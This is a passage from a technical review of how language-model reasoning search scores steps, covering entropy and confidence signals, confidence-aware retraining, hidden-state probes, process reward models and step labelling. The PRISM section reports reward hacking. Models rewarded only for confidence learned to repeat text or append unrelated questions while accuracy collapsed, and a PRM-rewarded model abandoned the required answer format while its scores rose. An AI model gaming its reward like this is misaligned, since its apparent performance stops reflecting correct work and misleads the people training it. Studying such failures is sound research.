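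The step result has limits that matter for search. The five models read solutions that other models had written, and a generator's entropy on its own steps may behave differently. The AUC is for the change in entropy, so the level of entropy could still be informative. The comparison also pooled steps from different problems and never compared two continuations of the same prefix. The result is strong evidence against using a single entropy drop to detect errors, but weaker evidence about ranking continuations of the same prefix.

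The level of entropy has predicted whether complete answers are correct better in some studies than in others. *REWIND* (2026) found that mean token entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.746 in repeated attempts at the MATH500 problems. *STEP* (2026) found that entropy had an AUC between 0.49 and 0.59 for both models on four benchmarks outside mathematics, covering general knowledge, common sense, reading and school science.

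### When falling entropy tracks correctness

Entropy can also be measured over final answers. The generator finishes a prefix several times, and the entropy is low if most of the endings agree. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, asked when a fall in this answer entropy means progress towards the right answer. For a question *q* and reasoning *c*, they define two changes at step *k*:

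$$\delta_k=H(A\mid q,c_{<k})-H(A\mid q,c_{\le k})$$

$$\Delta^{*}_k=\ln\frac{p(\text{correct}\mid q,c_{\le k})}{p(\text{correct}\mid q,c_{<k})}$$

Here *δₖ* is the fall in answer entropy, and *Δ\*ₖ* is positive when the correct answer has become more likely. The assumption is that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^{*}_k\mid\delta_k>0\big]\ge\varepsilon_k>0$$

Under this assumption, steps that make the model more certain of its answer raise the probability of the correct answer on average. Individual steps may still lower that probability, and the assumption doesn't cover steps that raise entropy or leave it unchanged.

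A step can lower answer entropy without making a correct answer more likely. In the earlier example of the triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15, half the continuations of a prefix might end in the correct area, 84, while the other half mistakenly use 16 for the last side and end in 86.8. If the wrong side goes into the formula at the next step, 90% of continuations might then end in 86.8. Answer entropy would fall from 0.69 to 0.33 nats, even though the chance of a correct answer would drop from 50% to 10%.

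To see how often real models behave well, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested sixteen open-weight models on four benchmarks. They sampled one chain of reasoning per question, stopped at regular points, and finished the chain 16 times from each point. They then measured the correlation, along each chain, between answer entropy and the negative log-probability of the correct answer. A positive correlation means that the model tends to become more certain and more correct together. These are the averages for four models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of good responses:

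| Generator | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | MATH algebra, before | MATH algebra, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.36 | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.32 | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.30 | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

Training seems to cause the improvement. When the team fine-tuned the base version of Gemma-2-2B on worked GSM8K solutions, the correlation rose from negative to positive during the run. Harder problems lower the correlation, and on MATH the average correlation was negative for nine of the sixteen models.

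One of the nine, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.80 on GSM8K and −0.77 on MATH. The experiment capped generation at 600 tokens, so this model may have reached the limit before answering. Its unfinished endings would then have counted as agreeing, because the experiment treated all unreadable outputs as the same answer.

The team did not test the assumption directly, because that would need estimates at every step. The correlations also follow one chain at a time, so they don't show whether answer entropy can rank sibling steps. The measurement needs 16 endings per prefix, which is a lot of compute for a score meant to avoid the compute a second model would need.

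Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, used a version that needs less compute, with five endings after each step. On 300 GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-7B was right 68.8% of the time when answer entropy never rose from one step to the next, and 46.8% when it rose at least once. The total fall in entropy did not predict correctness. It was slightly larger for wrong chains, some of which settled quickly on a wrong answer.

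The accuracy gap between chains with steadily falling entropy and other chains shrank to an average of 9.1 points when Zhao repeated the run with three random seeds, but it was 33.3 points on 500 MATH problems. In the first GSM8K experiment, chains with steadily falling entropy were still wrong 31% of the time. Zhao needed the complete chain to apply the rule. Zhao also used only one chain per problem, so part of the gap may exist because the chains with steadily falling entropy came from easier problems, although the gap remained after Zhao controlled for difficulty.

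### Noisy steps and a clear overall trend

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, studied entropy from one token to the next and found that correct reasoning on AIME 2024 had more drops, and larger ones, than incorrect reasoning. They turned this into a training bonus. With *T* tokens of reasoning and a small threshold *ε* to ignore tiny changes, the bonus is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\ln(T+1)}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\max(H_{t-1}-H_t-\varepsilon,\,0)$$

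A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained with the bonus averaged 66.8% on five benchmarks, versus 64.2% with ordinary reinforcement learning. But the model received the bonus only when its final answer was correct, and Jiang and colleagues warn that a drop does not show that a step is valid and is no substitute for checking the steps. A search can't use the safeguard that made the bonus work, because the final answer isn't known yet.

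In the same experiments, raw entropy in the trained model's GSM8K solutions changed direction about 610 times in an average of 1,324 tokens, or roughly once every two tokens. The rises and drops almost entirely cancelled out.

The step results and the whole-solution results can both be right. Suppose entropy falls by 0.01 nats more per step in correct solutions than in incorrect ones, and the entropy measured at each step has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The change over a single step is almost all noise, and its AUC is 0.52. After 20 steps, the gap has grown to 0.2 nats while the noise is still 0.1, so the AUC for the level of entropy is 0.92. Real solutions are messier because noise drifts and problems differ in difficulty, but the arithmetic shows why a trend that is obvious in an averaged plot can be useless for judging one step.

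Sibling steps are the hardest to tell apart by confidence because they share the whole prefix and differ only in the new step. The trend accumulated over the prefix is identical for both, so it cancels out. Longer units such as blocks should help, although none of these studies tested entropy on sibling blocks.

Some of the better entropy scores cannot be used on sibling steps. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (Gwak, Son and Kim, 2025) measures how evenly entropy is spread over a solution. It averages the entropy of each step, rescales these averages within the solution, and counts the jumps between neighbouring steps that are more than three standard deviations from the average change. Correct solutions tended to have few such jumps but large differences between their early and late parts, as if the model explored first and then settled.

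Choosing the one with the fewest jumps from five solutions worked fairly well. On AIME 2025, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 53% this way, compared with 48% for the lowest-entropy solution (a gap of about one and a half problems) and 40% for a random one. But the rescaling and the standard deviation both use every step of the solution, and a search has to choose before most of those steps have been generated.

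### Why a confident step can be wrong

The simplest cause of a confident error is that the model has learned something false. When asked how many committees of three can be formed from ten people, a model may write 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 with near-certainty at every token and omit the division by six that gives the correct answer, 120. Such errors are most likely to go unnoticed on the problems where search would be most useful. *REWIND* found that wrong answers tended to have lower entropy on questions the model seldom got right.

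A larger choice of candidates can then lower accuracy. When Gwak and colleagues picked Qwen3-8B's lowest-entropy solution on AIME 2025, accuracy fell from 63% with three samples to 60% with five and 56% with ten, while a random pick scored 67% or 68% throughout. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) targets confident errors by training the model to give less probability to the failed solutions that had the lowest perplexity.

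Good steps can also look uncertain for reasons unrelated to correctness. A generator might begin the same construction with "Drop a perpendicular", "Draw the altitude" or "Let *h* be the height". If the three openings are equally likely, the entropy at the first token is high, even though the mathematics is the same.

Zhou and colleagues found that digits, symbols and punctuation had higher average confidence than ordinary words in all five models, and that later pieces of a word had higher confidence than the first. So a step written in equations can score higher than the same step in prose. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) therefore separates uncertainty about whether an answer will succeed from variety among successful strategies. Likelihood has the same weakness because, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out, it ranks prefixes by how likely the generator was to write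 them.

A model that confidently accepts a wrong premise can stay confident in the steps that follow from it, as with the miscopied side in the triangle example. *FoE* (2026) links each error in a solution to the earlier error that led to it, and calls an error with no such source a root. In its model, new root errors are most likely where entropy is both high and variable. Entropy may therefore give some warning when a reasoning model first makes a mistake, but it may not while the model is working out the consequences.

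*InfoDensity* dropped every step after the first mistake, so it did not test whether confidence can identify good steps after an error. A search has to choose among those steps, and one guided by confidence may be especially bad at recovering. For example, after the generator miscopies a number, the valuable continuation is the one that stops to reread the question. If the generator gives that continuation a low probability, the search will discard it and keep those that continue calculating with the wrong number.

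Zhao found that the calibration error of a token-probability score rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth, because average confidence stayed nearly constant while accuracy varied. The experiment had no labels for individual steps, so this error measures how well the score predicts whether the final answer is correct.

Training can raise confidence as well. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for correct answers, using GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same question. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. On AIME 2024, its accuracy improved, but the part of its calibration error due to overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Overconfidence was already common before this training. Every base model the team tested on two years of another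 competition had a calibration error above 0.3.

The reward explains part of this. It depends only on the total probability that the model gives to correct solutions:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Expected reward is highest when all the probability is on correct solutions, even if a single solution has all of it. Ma and colleagues state that every optimum puts all the probability on one solution, which is too strong, because a model that divides its probability among several correct solutions earns the same reward. Still, the reward doesn't encourage variety, and the sharp preferences learned in training can carry over to new problems where they are wrong. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that models trained this way are systematically overconfident, and that good calibration has to be trained for separately.

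Asking the model for a percentage doesn't avoid the problem. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that small models gave the maximum confidence on 87% to 97% of questions. The AUC of their stated confidence ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, and only the few answers given less than maximum confidence raised it above the 0.5 expected by chance.

Overconfidence alone does not ruin a ranking, because sibling steps would stay in the same order if training raised every score by the same amount. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues generally found that answer entropy was more closely linked to correctness after training. But a ranking becomes less reliable when scores crowd together. In the GRPO run, the variance of confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the standard deviation fell from about 0.08 to 0.03. If the random score differences between two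 wordings of the same step do not shrink as much, they will determine the outcome of more comparisons.

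## Improving the internal signal by training

A generator's raw confidence is a poor guide to whether an individual step is correct, but a builder can try to train a better internal signal before adding a second model. The builder can retrain the generator so its token probabilities track correctness more closely, or leave it unchanged and train a probe on its internal activations. If either method made the scores good enough for search, the system would avoid the memory and delay of running another language model.

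### Search guided by step confidence

Ghasemabadi, Mills and colleagues, in *Guided by Gut*, built a full search around retrained confidence and compared it with majority voting and with PRMs. The search is a form of DVTS. With a budget of 32, it works as follows:

1. The system starts 16 trees from the question.
2. In each tree, the generator writes two candidates for the next step.
3. The system computes each candidate's confidence *C*, which is the inverse of its perplexity, and its novelty *N*, the share of its tokens that are new to that tree's reasoning.
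4. It keeps the candidate with the higher value of *C* + 0.5*N* and discards the other.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the tree reaches an answer. Near the limit of 16,000 tokens or 200 steps, the system inserts the words "Final Answer" to force one.
6. The 16 answers enter a vote weighted by confidence.

Novelty can outweigh a small difference in confidence. A candidate that mostly restates earlier work might have a confidence of 0.84 and a novelty of 0.1, for a total of 0.89. A candidate with a newer approach, a confidence of 0.80 and a novelty of 0.3 would score higher, with a total of 0.95. Novelty contributes little on average, though. Removing it lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 58.9% to 57.5%, and doubling its weight lowered accuracy to 51.9%.

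One of the team's examples shows how noisy the step scores are. The problem requires the sum 263 + 186, which is 449. At the fifth step, a candidate that reached 449 had a confidence of 0.73 and one that reached 459 had 0.79, and the search followed the wrong one. Two steps later, the generator redid the addition, and the correct sum scored 0.82 against 0.68.

### A reward that punishes confident mistakes

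To make confidence more reliable, the team retrained the generator with GRPO on 817 mathematics problems, which took about a day on two GPUs. The generator wrote eight answers to each problem. The reward for an answer depended on whether it was correct and on *C*, which here is an average over the last few steps, with the latest steps counting most:

$$r=\begin{cases}1+C^4 & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 1-10\,C^4 & \text{if the answer is wrong}\end{cases}$$

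The fourth power makes the reward change slowly at low confidence and quickly at high confidence:

| Confidence | *C*⁴ | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 1.06 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.6561 | 1.66 | −5.56 |

Raising confidence from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore gains 0.6 points on a correct answer and loses 5.9 on a wrong one. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, its expected reward is

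$$p\,(1+C^4)+(1-p)(1-10\,C^4)=1+(11p-10)\,C^4$$

Higher confidence raises the expected reward only when *p* is above 10/11, or about 91%. Below that, the lowest possible confidence earns the most reward. Training therefore pushes the generator to separate near-certain answers from all the others, rather than to be 70% confident in answers that are right 70% of the time. This separation can be useful for ranking even if the confidence values are badly calibrated.

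GRPO compares answers to the same question, which also brings the training closer to what a search needs. If all eight answers are wrong, a reward for correctness alone scores them equally and provides no training signal, while this reward still favours the least confident answer. However, the training compares only complete answers, never two continuations of the same prefix.

Retraining widened the gap in average confidence between right and wrong answers. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.88 on wrong answers and from 0.97 to 0.95 on right ones. With the 7-billion-parameter version, it fell from 0.82 to 0.69 on wrong answers and from 0.96 to 0.94 on right ones.

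### Comparison with majority voting

These are the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, averaged over four runs with a budget of 32:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 52.2% |
| Search, no retraining | 54.5% |
| Search, retrained to reward correct answers only | 54.9% |
| Search, retrained with the confidence reward but zero for every wrong answer | 54.0% |
| Search, retrained with the full reward | 58.9% |

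The penalty for confident mistakes is essential, since the other two rewards barely changed the result. But on a test as short as AIME, the 4.4-point gain from retraining is only about 1.3 problems. The best of the four runs with the full method scored 66.7%, almost eight points above the average, so the variation between runs is larger than the gain.

Ghasemabadi and colleagues also do not say whether the majority vote ran on the original weights or the retrained ones, and they label both methods with the base model's name. If the vote ran on the original weights, the fair comparison is with search before retraining, which beats the vote by 2.3 points, or less than one problem. The 6.7-point gap between the vote and the full method would then combine the effects of search and retraining. Retraining could also help a plain vote, for example by making the samples more varied. A builder who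 tries this method should also run a majority vote on the retrained model.

Search's advantage over the vote was smaller with the 7-billion-parameter model. Across four mathematics benchmarks and budgets of 32 and 64, search led by 0.2 to 1.7 points in seven of the eight comparisons. In the other, on AIME 2024, search scored 71.7% and the vote scored 72.2%.

The team's headline result is that the 1.5-billion-parameter model with search matches a 32-billion-parameter model that writes a single chain. That comparison uses the small model's best run, which scored 66.7% against the large model's 66.9%. The small model's average was eight points below the large model's score.

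On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, a simple two-candidate search scored 16.5% with raw confidence, compared with 16.9% for a single chain. With retrained confidence it scored 20.1%, even though the retraining used only math problems. This is good evidence that the benefit carries over to other subjects, but the comparison doesn't include a single chain from the retrained model, so some of the gain may come from writing better candidates rather than choosing better between them.

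The experiments also don't show how much the step scores contribute, because the team did not test a version that chose between the two candidates at random. With the budget fixed at 32, giving each tree four candidates per step lowered accuracy from 58.9% to 47.0%, and eight candidates lowered it to 44.0%. Ghasemabadi and colleagues attribute the drop to lost diversity, since wider choices leave only eight or four trees. Whatever the cause, using confidence to choose among more candidates did not make up for having fewer answers in the vote.

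### Comparison with PRMs, and the cost

The team compared confidence with three PRMs using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a model that writes short solutions, and did not retrain it. All four scorers guided the same kind of search. With a budget of 32, the results were:

| Scorer | AMC23 | MATH500 | Minutes per question | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 60.0% | 81.1% | 1.5 | 23 GB |
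| RLHFlow, 8B | 61.7% | 80.7% | 1.6 | 25 GB |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 63.3% | 82.0% | 1.5 | 23 GB |
| Confidence and novelty | 65.0% | 80.0% | 0.2 | 5 GB |

Confidence scored 1.7 points higher than the best PRM on AMC23, a difference of less than one of its 40 competition problems. It scored two points lower on MATH500, a difference of ten problems. For this generator, confidence was about as accurate as a PRM, ran about eight times faster and used a fifth of the memory.

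The result seems to conflict with *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, where widening a beam search guided by perplexity either didn't help or made results worse. The step confidence in Guided by Gut is almost the same score as perplexity, but its search can tolerate more bad choices because it uses sixteen separate trees and a final vote. The comparison also doesn't cover reasoning models, which write much longer chains, so it doesn't show whether confidence would match a PRM there.

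The search uses less memory than majority voting but saves hardly any time. The first version of *Guided by Gut* (2025) reports that, with the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and a budget of 32, majority voting took 2.8 minutes per question and used 18 GB, while the search took 2.7 minutes and used 11 GB. At a budget of 64, both took 5.1 minutes, with voting using 32 GB and the search 18 GB. The search needs less memory because it discards one of every two candidates and therefore keeps half as many chains in the KV cache, which stores results for tokens already processed.

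### Probes that read hidden states

As a generator processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The token probabilities come from the last layer's hidden state and leave out much of the information in the others. A probe uses the hidden states directly. It may be a single linear layer, and training it doesn't change the generator.

*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used probes to judge the intermediate answers a reasoning model reaches before it outputs "wait" and checks its work. *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and Hong, 2025) used a probe to guide a beam search. *ReProbe* compared its probe with eight PRMs.

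| Probe | Input | Training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Last-layer hidden state at the end of a passage with an answer | Gemini 2.0 Flash compared each intermediate answer with the true one |
| Chen and colleagues | Activations of selected attention heads at the end of a step | Correct steps from worked solutions, paired with wrong steps that GPT-4o wrote |
| ReProbe | Hidden states from all layers, over the whole step | A judge model, which had the true answer, marked each step |

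For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Zhang and colleagues' probes separated right from wrong intermediate answers with an AUC of 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on logic puzzles. On MATH, stopping the chain as soon as the probe was confident in an answer cut tokens by up to 24% with no loss of accuracy. The probes also had some success before the answer appeared, with an accuracy of 65% a tenth of the way through a passage and 69% halfway through, compared with 79% at the end. Some of that early success may only reflect how easy the question was.

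Chen and colleagues trained on pairs of correct and wrong steps that follow the same earlier steps, which is closer to what a search needs. The best individual attention heads identified correct steps with up to 85% accuracy. However, the correct steps came from a dataset and the wrong ones from GPT-4o, so a probe could score well partly by detecting a difference in style.

Chen and colleagues used a beam search that combined the probe's score with the average token probability. It averaged 58.7% on five benchmarks with LLaMA-2 13B, compared with 57.2% for a majority vote. With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, the averages were 77.6% and 76.7%. In a control test on a set of arithmetic word problems, LLaMA-2 13B scored 55.7% when the probe helped choose the steps and 51.6% when they were chosen at random, so the probe's scores contributed. The team did not test a PRM.

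### ReProbe against PRMs

ReProbe has fewer than 10 million parameters, while the largest PRMs in the comparison have about 8 billion. Its developers had Qwen3-8B write three solutions to each of 10,800 mathematics problems, then trained the probe on about 32,000 labelled solutions in four GPU-hours. They measured how well each scorer found wrong steps using PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve. Guessing does not score 0.5 on this measure. Its score depends on how many steps are wrong, so the numbers are comparable only within a column:

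| Scorer, on steps by Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | Planning and general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.129 | 0.368 |
| Perplexity | 0.160 | 0.369 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.514 | 0.595 |
| ReProbe, hidden states, labelled by Qwen3-8B | 0.498 | 0.667 |

The probe came close to the best PRM on mathematics and beat it elsewhere, while perplexity was barely better than guessing. The hidden states therefore contain a lot of information about errors that is missing from perplexity. In MBZUAI's *Verifying language model reasoning from the inside out* (2026), the developer Artem Shelmanov attributes the success outside mathematics to confidence being "more or less universal across domains". The evidence for that is mixed. When Zhang and colleagues applied a probe for school word problems to logic puzzles, its AUC fell to 0.56, and on AIME its calibration error rose to 0.25.

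The probe's advantage partly carried over to search. In a beam search that kept five prefixes and tried five continuations of each, the four versions of ReProbe averaged between 70.0% and 76.6% over seven benchmarks, compared with 70.7% and 71.6% for two strong PRMs. The version best at finding wrong steps was not the best at guiding the search. On MATH, all six beam searches scored below the 92.4% reported for a single answer from the same model. The large gains came on other benchmarks, such as calendar planning, where a single answer scored 23.5% and the best probe-guided search scored 48.0%.

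ReProbe did worse when the generator wrote long "thinking" chains. For Qwen3-32B, its PR-AUC on mathematics was 0.631, compared with 0.748 for the best PRM. The developers did not run beam search on thinking chains, but they tested best-of-10 with Qwen3-1.7B. The probe averaged 60.6% over five benchmarks, the same as perplexity, and the best PRM averaged 63.0%. The probe may have done worse on long chains because its training chains stopped after 1,024 tokens, which left out the later parts of long reasoning.

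The probe scored 500 MATH solutions in 13 or 14 seconds, compared with 34 seconds for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and almost six minutes for Math-Shepherd, a PRM of the same size. The difference between the two PRMs is due more to their software than their design. The reported 2.6- to 25-fold speed-up in scoring excludes the time the generator takes to write solutions, so the speed-up for a whole search would be smaller.

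A builder can also use both kinds of scorer. Calling the PRM only when the probe predicted an error avoided 56% of the PRM calls on MATH and matched the PRM's PR-AUC of 0.585.

### Finding the step that ruins a solution

A probe can be good at detecting wrong answers and still be a poor guide for search. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, using thinking chains from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They estimated the value of each chain's prefixes by completing the chain several times from many points. This let them distinguish wrong chains that stayed recoverable to the end from those that a single step had made almost unrecoverable.

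They first trained a probe to predict whether the final answer would be correct. It reached an AUC of 0.81 with both models, but a simple classifier that used only features of the text, such as how often the model backtracks, reached 0.78 with one and 0.77 with the other. Most of what the probe detected could therefore be detected from the text alone.

With the larger model, the probe rated 81% of the chains ruined by a single step as more likely right than wrong, but gave only 47% of the still-recoverable chains that rating. A search needs the opposite, because it should abandon ruined chains and keep recoverable ones. The team trained another probe to predict estimated values from the same hidden states, and it tended to score recoverable chains higher. The two probes differed in several other ways, so the change in labels may not fully explain the improvement.

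No single probe beat a simple rule at finding the step that ruined a chain. The rule ignores the reasoning and picks the step a fixed fraction of the way through the chain, which works fairly well because the fatal step usually comes late (the median position was 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger). With the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained to find the fatal step did no better than the rule in any of the ten runs. An average of five probes beat the rule in one of two training set-ups.

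Subhnil and colleagues think noisy labels are the main reason, since each value estimate used only 4 to 16 completions. The hidden states they stored also often came from slightly before the end of a step. A better probe may therefore be possible. The tests looked for a bad step within one chain and did not compare siblings, but they are still a reason to test how well a probe predicts value before using it to prune.

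### Internal information, outside labels

Retrained confidence and probes both use information from inside the generator, but training them requires external supervision. The reward in Guided by Gut checks the final answer against a known solution. All three probes are trained on labels that depend on true answers or worked solutions.

In one version of ReProbe, Qwen3-8B labels its own steps to train the probe, but the labelling prompt includes the correct answer. This version therefore can't be trained without problems whose answers are known, even though its developers call it self-supervised and MBZUAI describes it as needing no external verifier or human-annotated data.

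Compared with a PRM, a probe saves mainly on scorer size and training data. ReProbe used about 32,000 labelled solutions, while most of the PRMs in the comparison used 250,000 to 860,000. But a probe works only with the generator it was built for, because another model's hidden states have different meanings. A PRM reads text, so it can score any generator's output, though not always equally well. Probes also need access to the hidden states, which commercial interfaces seldom provide.

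Some internal information is available without correctness labels. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, asked three 32-billion-parameter models to rate their confidence each time they proposed an answer. They then compared the hidden states behind high and low ratings. Adding the difference to the hidden states partway through a chain made the models recheck less and shortened the chains by about 1,300 tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy. So this signal affects when a model stops, but the experiment didn't test whether it distinguishes good steps from bad ones.

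### Training on confidence alone

In *PRISM*, Ghimire, Feng and colleagues (2026) show how training can fail when it rewards confidence without checking the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH problems with GRPO, using low entropy, high average log-probability or high self-certainty as the only reward. Accuracy rose quickly during the first pass through the data, then collapsed in all three cases. It held up longest with self-certainty as the reward, but average self-certainty stayed high after accuracy had fallen. Over the whole run, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was close to zero.

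The models had learned to raise their confidence without solving the problem. Those trained for low entropy repeated themselves, since repeated text is easy to predict. The one trained for self-certainty added new, unrelated questions to its answers. The reward did not measure correctness, so nothing in the training discouraged this. Guided by Gut uses the same training algorithm, but its reward falls sharply when a confident answer is wrong.

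Ghimire and colleagues then tried a PRM as the reward, both alone and together with self-certainty. They call the combination PRISM. These are the scores after six passes through the training data:

| Reward for Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.6% | 57.8% |
| Self-certainty only | 1.1% | 12.4% |
| PRM only | 74.6% | 62.0% |
| PRM and self-certainty (PRISM) | 82.3% | 63.6% |
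| Known correct answers | 84.6% | 67.2% |

Training on self-certainty alone doesn't always cause this collapse. With Qwen2.5-7B and a harder set of problems, it lowered GSM8K accuracy from 57.1% to 46.6% but raised MATH500 accuracy from 61.4% to 69.8%. The PRM was also unsafe as the only reward. Partway through training, the smaller model stopped putting its final answers in the required box, so the checker marked them wrong while the PRM's scores kept rising. Adding self-certainty to the reward fixed this because it encouraged the model to follow the format.

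The team also measured how well each score separated right from wrong answers on MATH500. Before training, self-certainty had an AUC of 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, while the PRM had 0.89. Training with both rewards raised self-certainty's AUC to 0.77. PRISM improved the internal signal without an answer key for the training problems, but it needed a 7-billion-parameter external model. Ghimire and colleagues warn that if the PRM misses an error, the generator may learn to repeat it.

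## Training an external value model

An external value model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a score instead of predicting the next token. Like the probes above, it needs labels from outside the generator. Builders get them from people, from repeated completions of each prefix, or from a judging model. These sources differ in cost and in what they measure.

### Correct steps and promising prefixes

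A label can record whether the latest step is correct, or it can record the value of the prefix, meaning its chance of success. Papers often call both kinds of scorer a process reward model. In the earlier problem of the triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15 and area 84, the generator might propose these three next steps (the values are invented):

| Next step | Correct? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Start Heron's formula with half the perimeter, 21 | Yes | 95% |
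| Find the angle between sides 13 and 14 from its cosine, 5/13 | Yes | 40%, because the generator often rounds the angle and misses 84 |
| Start Heron's formula with half the perimeter, 22 | No | 30%, because the generator sometimes rechecks the sum |

A perfect correctness scorer rates the first two steps equally, so a search would have to choose between them at random. A perfect value model ranks all three. If the generator caught the bad sum 60% of the time, the value model would score the wrong step above the angle step, and the search should follow that ranking if only the final answer matters.

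Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* and train their own scorers, the Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models, for correctness. They think value models are better suited to search, because the most clearly correct step may not lead to the right answer. They tested a search in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated eight candidates at each step and the search kept the one the PRM scored highest. With the 7-billion-parameter PRM, the search averaged 63.5% over seven benchmarks, compared with 62.5% for a majority vote among eight answers. With the 72-billion-parameter PRM, it averaged 66.6%, almost the same as the 66.5% from choosing among eight finished answers with a reward model of that size.

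Labelling instructions can make a step's label depend on whether the step is logical rather than whether it leads toward the answer. *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers subjects beyond mathematics, uses a rubric that accepts a step in the wrong direction if the approach is logical.

The target also affects how to score a complete solution. If three steps are each independently 90% likely to be correct, the chance that all three are correct is 0.9³, or 73%. If the value after each step is 90%, the chance of success is still 90%, because the last value already reflects the earlier steps. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using the last score for scorers trained on completions, and the product or the minimum for scorers trained on correctness. The choice may matter little in practice. With one public scorer trained on completions, the last score gave 64.1%, the product 64.2% and the minimum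 64.5%.

### Human labels

Lightman and colleagues asked people to mark each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. Training used labels only up to the first mistake, so labellers had to find that mistake in each wrong solution.

Because human labels are expensive, the team mostly asked people to label solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that reached a wrong final answer. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions. In a simulation where a large PRM replaced the human labellers, a similar selection rule needed about 2.6 times less data than random selection.

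The drawback of this saving is that the dataset contains far more wrong answers than the generator would normally produce, so the team considered its solutions unsuitable as the only training data for a scorer that learns from final answers. The solutions also all came from one GPT-4-based generator, so a scorer trained on them may be less reliable on another model's solutions.

### Labels from repeated completions

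Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with a model that finishes the solution *N* times from each step. If *a\** is the correct answer and *aⱼ* is the answer from completion *j*, the step can get either of two labels:

$$\text{soft label}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}(a_j=a^{*})\qquad\qquad \text{hard label}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if any } a_j=a^{*}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

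The soft label estimates the value of the prefix. The hard label records only whether success is possible, and it is more likely to be positive as *N* grows. If a wrong step leaves a 5% chance of recovery, it gets a positive hard label 34% of the time with eight completions (1 − 0.95⁸) and 96% of the time with 64. *Math-Shepherd* reports this effect in a manual check of 160 steps from school word problems, where hard labels were 86% accurate with four completions and less accurate with more.

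The method needs no human labellers, but it does need problems with known answers and a lot of compute. *Math-Shepherd* generated eight completions from each step of about 440,000 solutions. If those solutions averaged eight steps, that would be about 28 million completions. The labels also depend on the model that writes the completions. On a hard problem, that model may fail every time it continues from a correct step, and the step then gets a label of zero.

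*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the leniency by measuring progress. It divides the success rate after a step by the success rate before it, and labels the step good if the ratio is at least 0.8. A step that cuts the success rate from 60% to 30% has a ratio of 0.5, so it is labelled bad, although its hard label would be positive. On ProcessBench, the benchmark of human-labelled solutions, this rule raised the scorer's result from 73.2 to 75.2. Requiring a ratio of at least 1 lowered it to 72.3, probably because random error in the estimates made many harmless steps look like setbacks.

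The progress ratio ranks siblings in the same order as value does, because siblings share the same earlier success rate. Turning the ratio into a yes-or-no label discards most of that order.

### Labels from a judging model

A language model can also check a solution paragraph by paragraph and report the first mistake. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to label 860,000 solutions this way. This method takes one long call per solution instead of eight completions per step. Their prompt doesn't include the correct answer.

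The judge's main bias is to overlook mistakes. On the olympiad-level part of ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted 90.9% of the correct solutions but located the first mistake in only 36.6% of the flawed ones. A scorer trained on labels from such a judge learns to rate many wrong steps as correct.

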